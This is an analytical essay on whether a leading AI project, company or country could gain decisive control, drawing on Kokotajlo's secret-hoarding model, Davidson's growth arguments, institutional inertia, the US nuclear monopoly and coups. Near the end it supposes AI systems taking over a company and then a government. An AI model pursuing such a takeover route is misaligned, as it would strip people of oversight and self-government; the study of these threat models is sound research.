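A leading firm has some of the same advantages as a conqueror. Each success helps fund the next, and the leader can take on its rivals one at a time or buy off a member of their coalition.

A firm can't normally seize its rivals' factories or forbid their owners to start again. In the contest models, one defeat eliminates a kingdom, but a company that loses most of its customers can survive on the rest and come back years later with a better product. The leader therefore has to keep winning the same customers from its competitors year after year.

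Another difference is that a firm's customers can leave, whereas people in a conquered province don't choose their ruler. Large customers may also pay extra to keep a second supplier in business, as IBM did with AMD. Britain similarly subsidised Napoleon's enemies, but in business such support is common because anyone who buys from a monopoly has a direct interest in ending it.

These protections last only while the state is stronger than the firm and willing to use its strength. The East India Company began as a group of London merchants with a royal charter, and its army went on to conquer much of India. The British government took control of India from the company only in 1858, after a great revolt.

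## Can a lead grow until the rivals no longer matter?

The East India Company needed an army to turn a lead in trade into control of India. Kokotajlo and Davidson each describe how a leader might take control with little or no fighting. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader keeps its discoveries secret until its technology is decades ahead of everyone else's. In Davidson's, the leader's economy grows until all the others are tiny by comparison.

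### Hoarding ideas

Kokotajlo's 2019 model has several research projects, each making discoveries at its own rate. A project can publish a discovery for everyone to use or keep it for itself. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, while the leader finds 10 and keeps them secret. The leader gains 100 ideas a year and each rival gains 90, so its lead grows even though the rivals together do nine times as much research.

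This was his answer to people who said that one project could never innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. The project can widen its lead without doing so, as long as the others keep publishing. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the lead grows even faster.

He thought that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, and that a three-year lead would be enough if progress ran 10 times faster, or a four-month lead if it ran 100 times faster.

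One reader doubted the 30-year figure. Kokotajlo had imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, and the reader replied that its tanks would soon run out of fuel because the world of 1910 couldn't supply enough. Kokotajlo thought Germany would conquer western Europe first, or else reorganise its economy within a year or two. Another reader noted that a secretive AI project is more like a country with one company 30 years ahead of the world than a whole country that far ahead, but thought Kokotajlo's argument still held.

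Kokotajlo also sketched how the lead might arise. In his scenario, the top AI companies "go quiet", and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks and spying then cut its lead to six months, which he compared to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

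### Ahead in ideas, but not in time

Kokotajlo found the larger mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a clock-time lead, which is how long the second-placed project would need to reach the leader's current position.

He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. At 10 metres per second, the gap between them is 30 metres. At 30 metres per second it is 90 metres, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the first car's acceleration came from a strong wind that pushed both cars equally, the gap in metres would grow only a little, so the gap in seconds would shrink as both cars sped up.

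Public research helps both the leader and its rivals. In the example below, nine tenths of all new ideas are public and the leader finds the rest. Its rival relies on public ideas and starts three years behind.

| Speed of progress | Public ideas per year | Leader's own ideas per year | Leader's secret ideas | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 1 | 27 | 3 years |
| 10 times faster, after one year | 90 | 10 | 37 | 5 months |
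| 100 times faster, after another year | 900 | 100 | 137 | 8 weeks |

The leader has five times as many secrets as before, but the rival could reach the leader's current position in eight weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

The correction is less damaging than it looks, because the lead that the leader needs, measured in years, also shrinks. In this example, a lead of 270 ideas equals 30 years at the normal pace, three years at 10 times that pace, or about four months at 100 times. Measured in ideas, the leader began with a tenth of the lead it needed and now has half. If nothing leaked, it would have all 270 ideas after another 16 months. At the normal pace, it would have needed 243 years.

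A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to take over the world depends on ideas or on clock time. He said "Maybe" to ideas, and thought a better model would measure the lead in ideas. If so, a leader can't rely on the lead it starts with, but it may still win by adding to its secrets quickly enough.

The leader's share of research also matters a great deal. A leader with the same three-year head start that makes 30 percent of all discoveries, instead of 10, reaches that point after about a year and a half. Kokotajlo likewise thought that 30 percent of the important research would probably be enough for a single company.

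### How long do secrets last?

Suppose a fixed fraction of the leader's secrets leaks each year. Its hoard stops changing once it loses ideas as fast as it finds new ones:

hoard = own discoveries per year / fraction leaked per year

If a fifth of the leader's secret ideas leak each year, a secret lasts five years on average. At the normal pace, the leader's stock of secrets falls from 27 ideas towards 5. At 100 times the pace, it grows towards 500, far more than the leader needs. But if leaks also become 100 times faster, so that a secret lasts less than three weeks on average, the stock again falls towards 5.

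So the argument depends on whether leaks speed up along with research. Kokotajlo expected them to speed up only a little, because the people involved would still be humans working in ordinary companies and governments. One commenter thought copying stolen code would speed up about as much as everything else, since the thieves would have AI too. In his review, Kokotajlo was unsure whether slow leaks would be enough for his argument to hold.

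England tried to hoard its technology during the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of textile machinery and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the designs, sailed to America. Within a few years he was running a mill in Rhode Island. Kokotajlo replied that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does. He is probably right, but a project can't use its secrets widely without letting more people see the results.

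Knowing a design is also of little use to a rival that can't build it. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years because it already had shipyards, steelworks and gun factories. A country without them could not have built such a ship even with stolen plans.

### Can a secretive project pay its bills?

Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology will fall behind, because other companies license their inventions and spend the money on inventing more.

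Suppose two projects each have $10 billion a year. One sells its technology and doubles its budget every year. The other keeps everything secret and relies on investors, whose contributions grow by 10 percent a year. After three years, the first has $80 billion a year to spend and the second has about $13 billion. The secretive project needs to get six times as much out of every dollar to keep up.

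Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies often survive for years without making a profit. DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered. But he came to accept that surviving without profit would be harder in a boom, because an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later.

He also suggested that one project might have more computing power than the others. Christiano answered that a project with more than all the others combined would already account for so much of the world's spending that it would resemble a coalition of states more than a company.

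One way around the objection is for a project to sell what its technology does without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano thought that a project with much better technology could take over the world by selling products in the normal way. Kokotajlo doubted that any product was good enough for that, because such a successful company would eventually be nationalised, taxed or copied.

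The other way is for a government to pay, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo imagined a state that taxes a booming economy and spends the money on a secret AI project. The project's budget grows as fast as the economy, and it can use everything the private sector publishes. This answers the objection for a large state, but not for a company. Even a large state could still be outspent by its rivals together. If a country with a quarter of world output spends 5 percent of its income this way, the other countries could outspend it three to one by pooling the same share of theirs.

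### When bigger economies grow faster

Davidson's argument starts with economic growth rather than secrecy. For most of recent history, output in leading economies has grown by a fairly steady percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion.

This might change if AI and robots could do all the work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Forethought represents this feedback with the formula:

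Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's initial output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too.

Suppose two blocs begin with 60 and 40 percent of world output and don't trade or copy each other. We choose k so that at first the larger bloc grows 3 percent a year and the smaller one 2 percent.

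| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc's share of total output changes little for twenty years, then falls almost to zero. A few months later, the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output. That is impossible, so the formula can only describe growth before it reaches physical limits.

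The smaller bloc follows exactly the same growth curve, always about 17 years behind. This constant lead in time becomes an enormous lead in size because growth is speeding up. Davidson gives the example of a leader 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as its rival.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson first considers trade between countries. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on their combined output, so a leader needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow all the others.

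Davidson thinks it is plausible that a country leading in AI could extend its lead until its rivals no longer matter. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the United States similarly increased its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce a little over 70 percent of the world total. If China did so instead, it would produce about two thirds.

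The British precedent is weaker than it seems. Britain's rise took four centuries, and at the end it still produced less than a tenth of world output. The precedent also doesn't show how hard it is to go from a quarter of world output to two thirds, since at that size the leader has to outgrow all the other large economies.

Davidson's next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for instance, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A country that stopped trading would have to recreate many such products from scratch.

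Davidson imagines that all countries lose two thirds of their output when trade stops. The leader would keep its share, and he thinks permanent dominance might be worth the delay. In the formula, the length of the delay depends heavily on timing. If the larger bloc in our example lost two thirds of its output at the start, its takeoff would be delayed by 67 years. If it waited until year 33, the same loss would delay takeoff by only eight months.

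The losses might also be uneven. If the leader, with 60 units, lost two thirds of its output and the other bloc, with 40, lost only a third, the leader would end up with 20 units and the other bloc with about 27. A leader might avoid this by separating gradually, or it might threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, though the threat only works if the leader would come out ahead.

### Copying the leader

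Davidson considers technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to others, the most serious objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology.

Followers can sometimes reproduce an advance from just a hint of how it was made. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, or buy a leader's robot and take it apart.

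The leader's own companies would spread its technology too. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell advice to a German factory owner, who already has workers and machines. With their help, the factory might start making advanced robots in Germany. Each sale benefits the American seller and the German buyer, but it also spreads knowledge of the technology to the rest of the world. For the United States to outgrow the others, its government would have to block sales that make the country richer.

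In 2025 Davidson concluded that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thought the most likely case was the United States and its allies extending their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. He was not very worried that a successful bloc would set a precedent for its own members to split.

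Diffusion can be very slow. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* reports that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* describes a January 2026 report in which the US Council of Economic Advisers expects AI to widen the gaps between countries and to benefit the United States most.

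A leader that wants control has to worry about its fastest followers, not the average one. Britain stayed far ahead of Mali, but the United States and Germany overtook it in industrial production before the First World War.

### What if the followers are six months behind?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion. In the comments, he argued that even if the leading country was inventing things 100 times faster than before, German engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new machine and learn to make it, and that the machine would be obsolete by the time they finished.

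Davidson replied that the engineers would also have AI, which should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed, provided their AI was equally good, but he was thinking of a period when it would not be. In his fast scenario, AI that is six months behind does research about 100 times more slowly. Davidson accepted that such a gap might be too large for Germany to close.

They disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected AI software to stop improving at some point, after which followers would soon have equally good AI. Factories and robots would take longer to build, so followers might still have years to catch up in those. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to start before the software boom ended, so by the time followers had good enough AI, the leader might already have more than half of the world's useful factories and machines.

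His most extreme example was Israel outgrowing the rest of the world after getting six months ahead in self-improving AI. He immediately conceded that the United States has far more computing power and would probably catch up quickly, so he had to assume that it somehow didn't.

They also discussed whether companies like ASML could refuse to help. Davidson thought ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI developer instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson doubted that theft would be enough, because some of the knowledge is on computers that aren't connected to the internet and some is only in people's heads.

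Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about speed. Davidson would agree that the leader could outgrow the world if it had most of the useful machinery within six months of the end of the software boom. He is less confident than Kokotajlo that robots and factories could double in number every month or two so soon. Nobody has experience of an industry growing that fast, so both positions are guesses.

### When does a lead feed on itself?

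In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND, an American research organisation, that helps to separate these cases. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their computer hardware.

Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. Meanwhile, copying closes the gaps. If there is enough hardware, and if both gaps would close on their own, the lead still grows when:

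β × ρ > c × d

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The gap in technology closes at rate c, and the gap in use closes at rate d. The lead grows if β × ρ is greater than c × d. If both gaps close at 0.2 a year, c × d is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, because their product is 0.09. So a leader can pull away from rivals who copy it, even without self-improving AI.

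Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of simulations, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining cases, the leader was on a diverging path but on average only about 30 percent richer.

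These percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the key number, the yearly rate at which the technology gap changes by itself, at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Any positive value makes the gap feed itself, so the lead grows whatever the other numbers are. More than 60 percent of the draws were positive, so most of the divergence followed from the choice of range. The technology gap fed itself in 96 percent of the cases with a 100-fold gap.

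The simulations are more informative about when a follower can still respond. Sytsma assumed that once the leader was five times richer, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its construction of new hardware. The table shows how often this prevented a 100-fold gap.

| Strength of the restrictions | Technology gap feeds itself | Technology gap does not feed itself |
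|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

Restrictions worked better when they were imposed earlier. But when the technology gap was self-reinforcing, even strong restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in only about a quarter of cases at best. It is also hard to see how a follower would impose restrictions on the leader, whereas in today's chip controls the leading country restricts its rival.

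The model has only one follower, so it can't show what several rivals would achieve by sharing technology or hardware. Sharing would narrow the gap at the start, when it is easiest to close.

### Taking what nobody owns

A leader could also grow by claiming resources that have no owner. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that learned to collect the rest could have far more energy than everyone on Earth uses, without taking anything from its neighbours.

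Forethought doubts that this would by itself turn a modest lead into dominance. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. It would get a larger share if whoever arrived first could keep the others out.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. Technology may eventually reach its limits, and the others can then catch up. But if the country has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, it will still have far more resources than they do.

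### A single company

Davidson thinks a single company would need to be the only one with the best AI before it could outgrow the rest of the world. It might achieve this by automating its research before anyone else, then buying up most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need machines and factories.

The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company couldn't buy most of it. Davidson supposes the company starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion worth by then. If they took a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers, it would have only $1.7 trillion worth.

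Davidson later decided that the company's AI would be much better than that by the time it started building. He thought a plausible case might begin with $250 billion of physical capital and a six-month lead. The company's capital would then have to double about every 17 days. He still thought this was unlikely, but he was less confident than before.

A company has one advantage over a country, which is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors. But if a company was about to own most of the world's factories, its own government would see this and have strong reasons to step in, and the government would start out much stronger than the company.

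### Will growth speed up at all?

Most economists don't expect AI to make growth accelerate dramatically, mainly because many tasks depend on one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that calculates very quickly while a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. He calls such tasks weak links because the slowest ones hold back the rest.

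In a simple version of this idea, AI makes a share s of the economy's work a times more productive, and total output rises by a factor of:

1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Even if AI made it infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2 percent. If AI did the same for half of all work, output would double. To increase output a hundredfold, AI would have to do the same for 99 percent of all work.

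Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied this reasoning to the history of American automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that AI will make output about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30 percent a year by then, on the assumption that automation will come sooner.

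Research may also slow down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines AI that does AI research. If each doubling of total research effort produces less than a doubling of the AI labour available for research, each round of progress adds too little labour to sustain the pace, and growth slows.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. Even if it happened, they expected annual growth of only about 4 percent.

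*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects other forecasts. Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply about 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a scenario in which growth rises to 18 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests 30 percent or more.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a leader with a quarter of world output if the leader grows steadily at the given rate while everyone else grows at 2 percent.

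| Leader's annual growth | Time until it produces half of world output |
|---|---|
| 2.12% (Acemoglu) | more than 900 years |
| 4% (experts, if AI progress is rapid) | 57 years |
| 13% (Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario) | 11 years |
| 18% (Korinek and Suh) | 8 years |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 5 years |

At 4 percent, the other countries have two generations to copy the leader, and Britain's history suggests that some would. At 30 percent, they have about four years. The table also overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes that none of the leader's growth spreads to other countries.

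The economists' evidence comes from a period in which people always had to do part of the work. Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do all of it, so human labour would no longer be a weak link. Jones agrees that growth could accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon that will happen, and a leader's advantage may not last until then.

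### Is being richer enough?

Even a leader that pulls far ahead might not gain control. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still can't dictate to either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state needed a large economy to defend itself against a much richer one, but now it needs only enough nuclear missiles that some would survive an attack.

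Davidson admitted he had overlooked this, and replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to destroy or block those missiles eventually. That may be right, but the leader would then need a military breakthrough as well as a large economy, and its rivals would have a strong reason to act before it made that breakthrough.

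## How do slow-moving institutions affect the leader and its rivals?

A military breakthrough gives a country little power until its armed forces have learned to use it, and rivals can't stop a leader until their governments decide to act. Both steps can take years because governments, armies, firms and laws change slowly, which is called institutional inertia. The leader loses part of its lead to its own inertia but gains time from its rivals' inertia.

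### Inventing a weapon and learning to use it

The British navy, the best in the world at fighting with battleships, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. At first its admirals mainly wanted aircraft to find targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack by itself. In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Six months later, American carrier aircraft sank four of those six carriers at Midway.

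In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He called this combination adoption capacity. Expensive innovations favour rich states, but innovations that disrupt an organisation can favour smaller and newer actors because they have less to undo.

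The table uses three of his cases, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book, describes them.

| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | high | small | major powers moved further ahead of other states |
| Carrier warfare | high | great | most navies gave up or bought submarines and missiles instead |
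| Suicide bombing | low | great | al-Qaeda adopted it, but the older Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

The difficulty of changing an organisation hurts a leader that hasn't yet adapted, but it protects one that has, because its rivals must adapt too. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Spies can steal a ship's plans, but a crew still needs experience to land aircraft on it at night.

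A leader's earlier success can also become a burden. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. Germany had fewer old ships to replace, so the change helped it catch up.

The theory is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because it is hard to measure an organisation's ability to change before it tries to. The British case is also less one-sided than usually told. Twenty-one slow biplanes from a British carrier disabled three Italian battleships in Taranto harbour in November 1940, and Japanese officers studied the attack. Britain could use carriers well, but it had far fewer modern carrier aircraft than Japan or the United States, partly because its air force had controlled naval flying for most of the previous two decades.

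### Comparing two delays

Suppose a leader invents something and needs some time to adapt its organisation. A rival makes the same invention later and then has to adapt too. The period in which only the leader can use the invention is:

window = lead in invention + rival's delay − leader's delay

If both organisations are equally slow, the delays cancel out and the window is as long as the lead. The next table shows what happens when one is slower than the other. In the second row, invention is nine times faster, which shrinks a three-year lead to four months, but the organisations are as slow as before.

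| Lead in invention | Leader adapts in 2 years, rival in 3 | Leader adapts in 3 years, rival in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 4 months | 1 year and 4 months | none: the rival is ready 8 months earlier |

When research speeds up but organisations don't, adapting quickly matters more than being ahead in research. Kokotajlo worried that a lead measured in clock time would shrink during rapid progress. A leader that adapts quickly could still keep its advantage for a long time, because its rivals would be slow to use what they had copied, but a leader with a rigid army could lose its advantage before using it.

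### Does AI have to wait for institutions?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that institutions will set the pace at which AI changes the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and people and organisations learning to use those products. They expect this last step to take decades, however quickly the methods improve.

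Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They see early signs of the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

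The share of American employees who said they used AI at work doubled in two years to 40 percent, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). But redesigning a company around AI takes much longer than starting to use a chatbot, which an employee can do in an afternoon.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, objects that they looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic program, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already consulting ChatGPT about clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The group adds that only three adopters matter much for its forecasts: AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use a new model in its own research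 almost immediately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another argument for expecting rapid adoption, that very capable systems might work out for themselves how to fit into an organisation.

This is a strong reply about power, because a leader seeking control doesn't need every hospital and factory to use its technology. It applies better to AI companies than to armies, which Horowitz found slow. His example is the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The American military declined to fund its production, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. AI Futures Project also accepts that industry will face more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

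Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt AI. A small group could therefore use AI to sabotage a rival's computers long before any government could use it to run the rival's country.

### Why threatened states respond late

Free-riding explains why a state might leave resistance to others, but some states respond weakly even when their own survival is at stake. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, called this underbalancing and looked for its causes in domestic politics.

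He identified four problems. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat and what to do about it. They may belong to factions that distrust one another more than they fear the foreign enemy. The society may be divided. Finally, the government may be too weak to raise taxes and soldiers without risking its own fall. Balance-of-power theory treats a state as a single actor that can use everything it owns, and each of these problems makes that assumption less accurate.

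France between the world wars had all four. E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, a review of Schweller's later book on the subject, counts 35 changes of prime minister. Some French leaders thought Hitler was bluffing. Others thought only the threat of war would stop him. A third group agreed he was dangerous but would have let him have Eastern Europe in return for peace in the West.

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany bordering France, which treaties required him to keep free of soldiers. France still had the stronger army, but had organised it for a long war of national survival and had no force ready for a quick, limited operation. The army's commander, General Maurice Gamelin, told ministers that a serious response would require mobilisation. The ministers led a caretaker government seven weeks before an election, and Britain did not want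 to fight. France protested but took no military action. Germany then fortified the border, which made it much harder for France to help its allies in the east.

Agreement among leaders isn't always enough either. British leaders came to see Germany as a threat, but they feared that rapid rearmament would damage the economy and cause unrest, and voters wanted the money spent on social programmes. They concentrated on fighters and other air defences. Schweller counts this as underbalancing, but the fighters helped save Britain in 1940. It can be hard to tell at the time whether a government is responding too weakly or saving its resources for what matters most.

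France before the First World War provides a partial test of Schweller's explanation. Until about 1898, quarrels between republicans, royalists and the Church held back military spending, because republicans feared that a stronger army would help their opponents at home. When those quarrels eased, France armed more effectively against Germany. But it had allied with Russia by 1894, while still divided. Signing a treaty may require less agreement at home than raising taxes for an army, so a divided country may find it easier to gain an ally than to build an army.

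A late response can still succeed if the rivals have large enough reserves. Brazil and Argentina did little about Paraguay's growing army before it attacked them in 1864 and 1865. They then allied with Uruguay and destroyed Paraguay's army by 1870. A fast-moving leader therefore has to take control before its rivals can mobilise.

Rapid technological progress would make that easier. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological change happens in ten years while people think and talk at their usual speed. That would be like living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, thought that a decision within 24 hours would probably have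 been quite different and much riskier. The period between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and the outbreak of war would have lasted eight months.

Inertia can also help the rivals if they have arranged in advance to resist. Members of a standing alliance don't have to negotiate a new treaty when one of them comes under attack, and a submarine captain with orders to retaliate doesn't need a parliamentary vote. But such arrangements work only against the kinds of attack the planners expected.

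### The American nuclear monopoly

If any modern state has had the chance to take control of all the others, it was probably the United States between August 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It also made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that it produced about 27 percent of the world's total output in 1950, nearly three times the Soviet Union's share.

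The monopoly was much weaker in practice than it sounds. In September 1945 American air planners listed 66 Soviet cities as important targets and estimated that destroying them would take at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. Official figures released decades later give the actual stockpile:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

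In April 1947 David Lilienthal, who headed the new civilian agency in charge of the atomic bombs, told President Harry Truman that none was assembled and ready to use. A trained team needed about two days to put one together. The air force had only around 30 bombers that could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets. The United States also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million by mid-1947.

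By late 1948 the main war plan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

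Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, privately urged American diplomats to demand that the Soviets withdraw from Berlin and eastern Germany, and to threaten their cities if they refused.

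Truman's government tried to negotiate instead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. No state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The authority would have been a singleton for one technology. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it would not accept inspections or the loss of its veto. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he had little reason to leave the American monopoly in place while the two sides worked out the details.

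Until about 1948, the United States could not have taken control even if it had wanted to, and a greater effort would not have changed this quickly. In August 1945, officers planning further attacks on Japan expected about three new bombs a month. At that rate, the United States would have had more than 60 bombs by mid-1947 instead of 13, but it would not have reached the planners' minimum of 123 until early 1949. The government let production slow down after the war, when many scientists went back to universities. Production recovered in 1948 with better designs that needed less material for each bomb.

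The slow start was partly due to a lack of will. Truman regarded the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians rather than an ordinary military tool, and he kept it under civilian control. Voters wanted their soldiers home. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In 1949 the CIA still put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first on 29 August 1949.

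Unwillingness mattered more later. By 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. An American attack would have done far more damage then than at any time during the monopoly, although the Soviet Union could have hit back. In 1950, after his navy secretary called for a preventive war, Truman publicly rejected such wars as a weapon of dictators. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, considered the idea and rejected it too.

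This history is only weak evidence that a future leader would hold back. The United States had too few bombs to exploit its monopoly, and the monopoly ended before it had built enough. We don't know what an American government would have done with 1,700 bombs and no Soviet ones. The United States did use its wealth to gain a great deal of influence. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and founded the NATO alliance in 1949, and many of the countries it came to lead had asked for its protection.

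### Taking over an institution from within

An ambitious group may not need to defeat a powerful institution if it can take control of that institution instead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo writes that small entities commonly gain control of large ones. When he pictured a company taking over the American government, he usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the company.

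Majority rules can give a small group a lot of leverage. Whoever owns 51 percent of a company's shares can usually appoint its directors. If that company owns 51 percent of a second, and the second owns 51 percent of a third, the same person controls the third with only about 13 percent of its capital. Similarly, a politician who controls most of a party that holds most of the seats can control a parliament with the support of just over a quarter of its members.

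This works only while everyone else keeps following the rules. People who seize power illegally need to give others a different reason to obey. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the armed forces that they have already won. Few officers want to join the losing side and fight their colleagues. In February 1981 rebel Spanish police seized the parliament in Madrid, but King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose them, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

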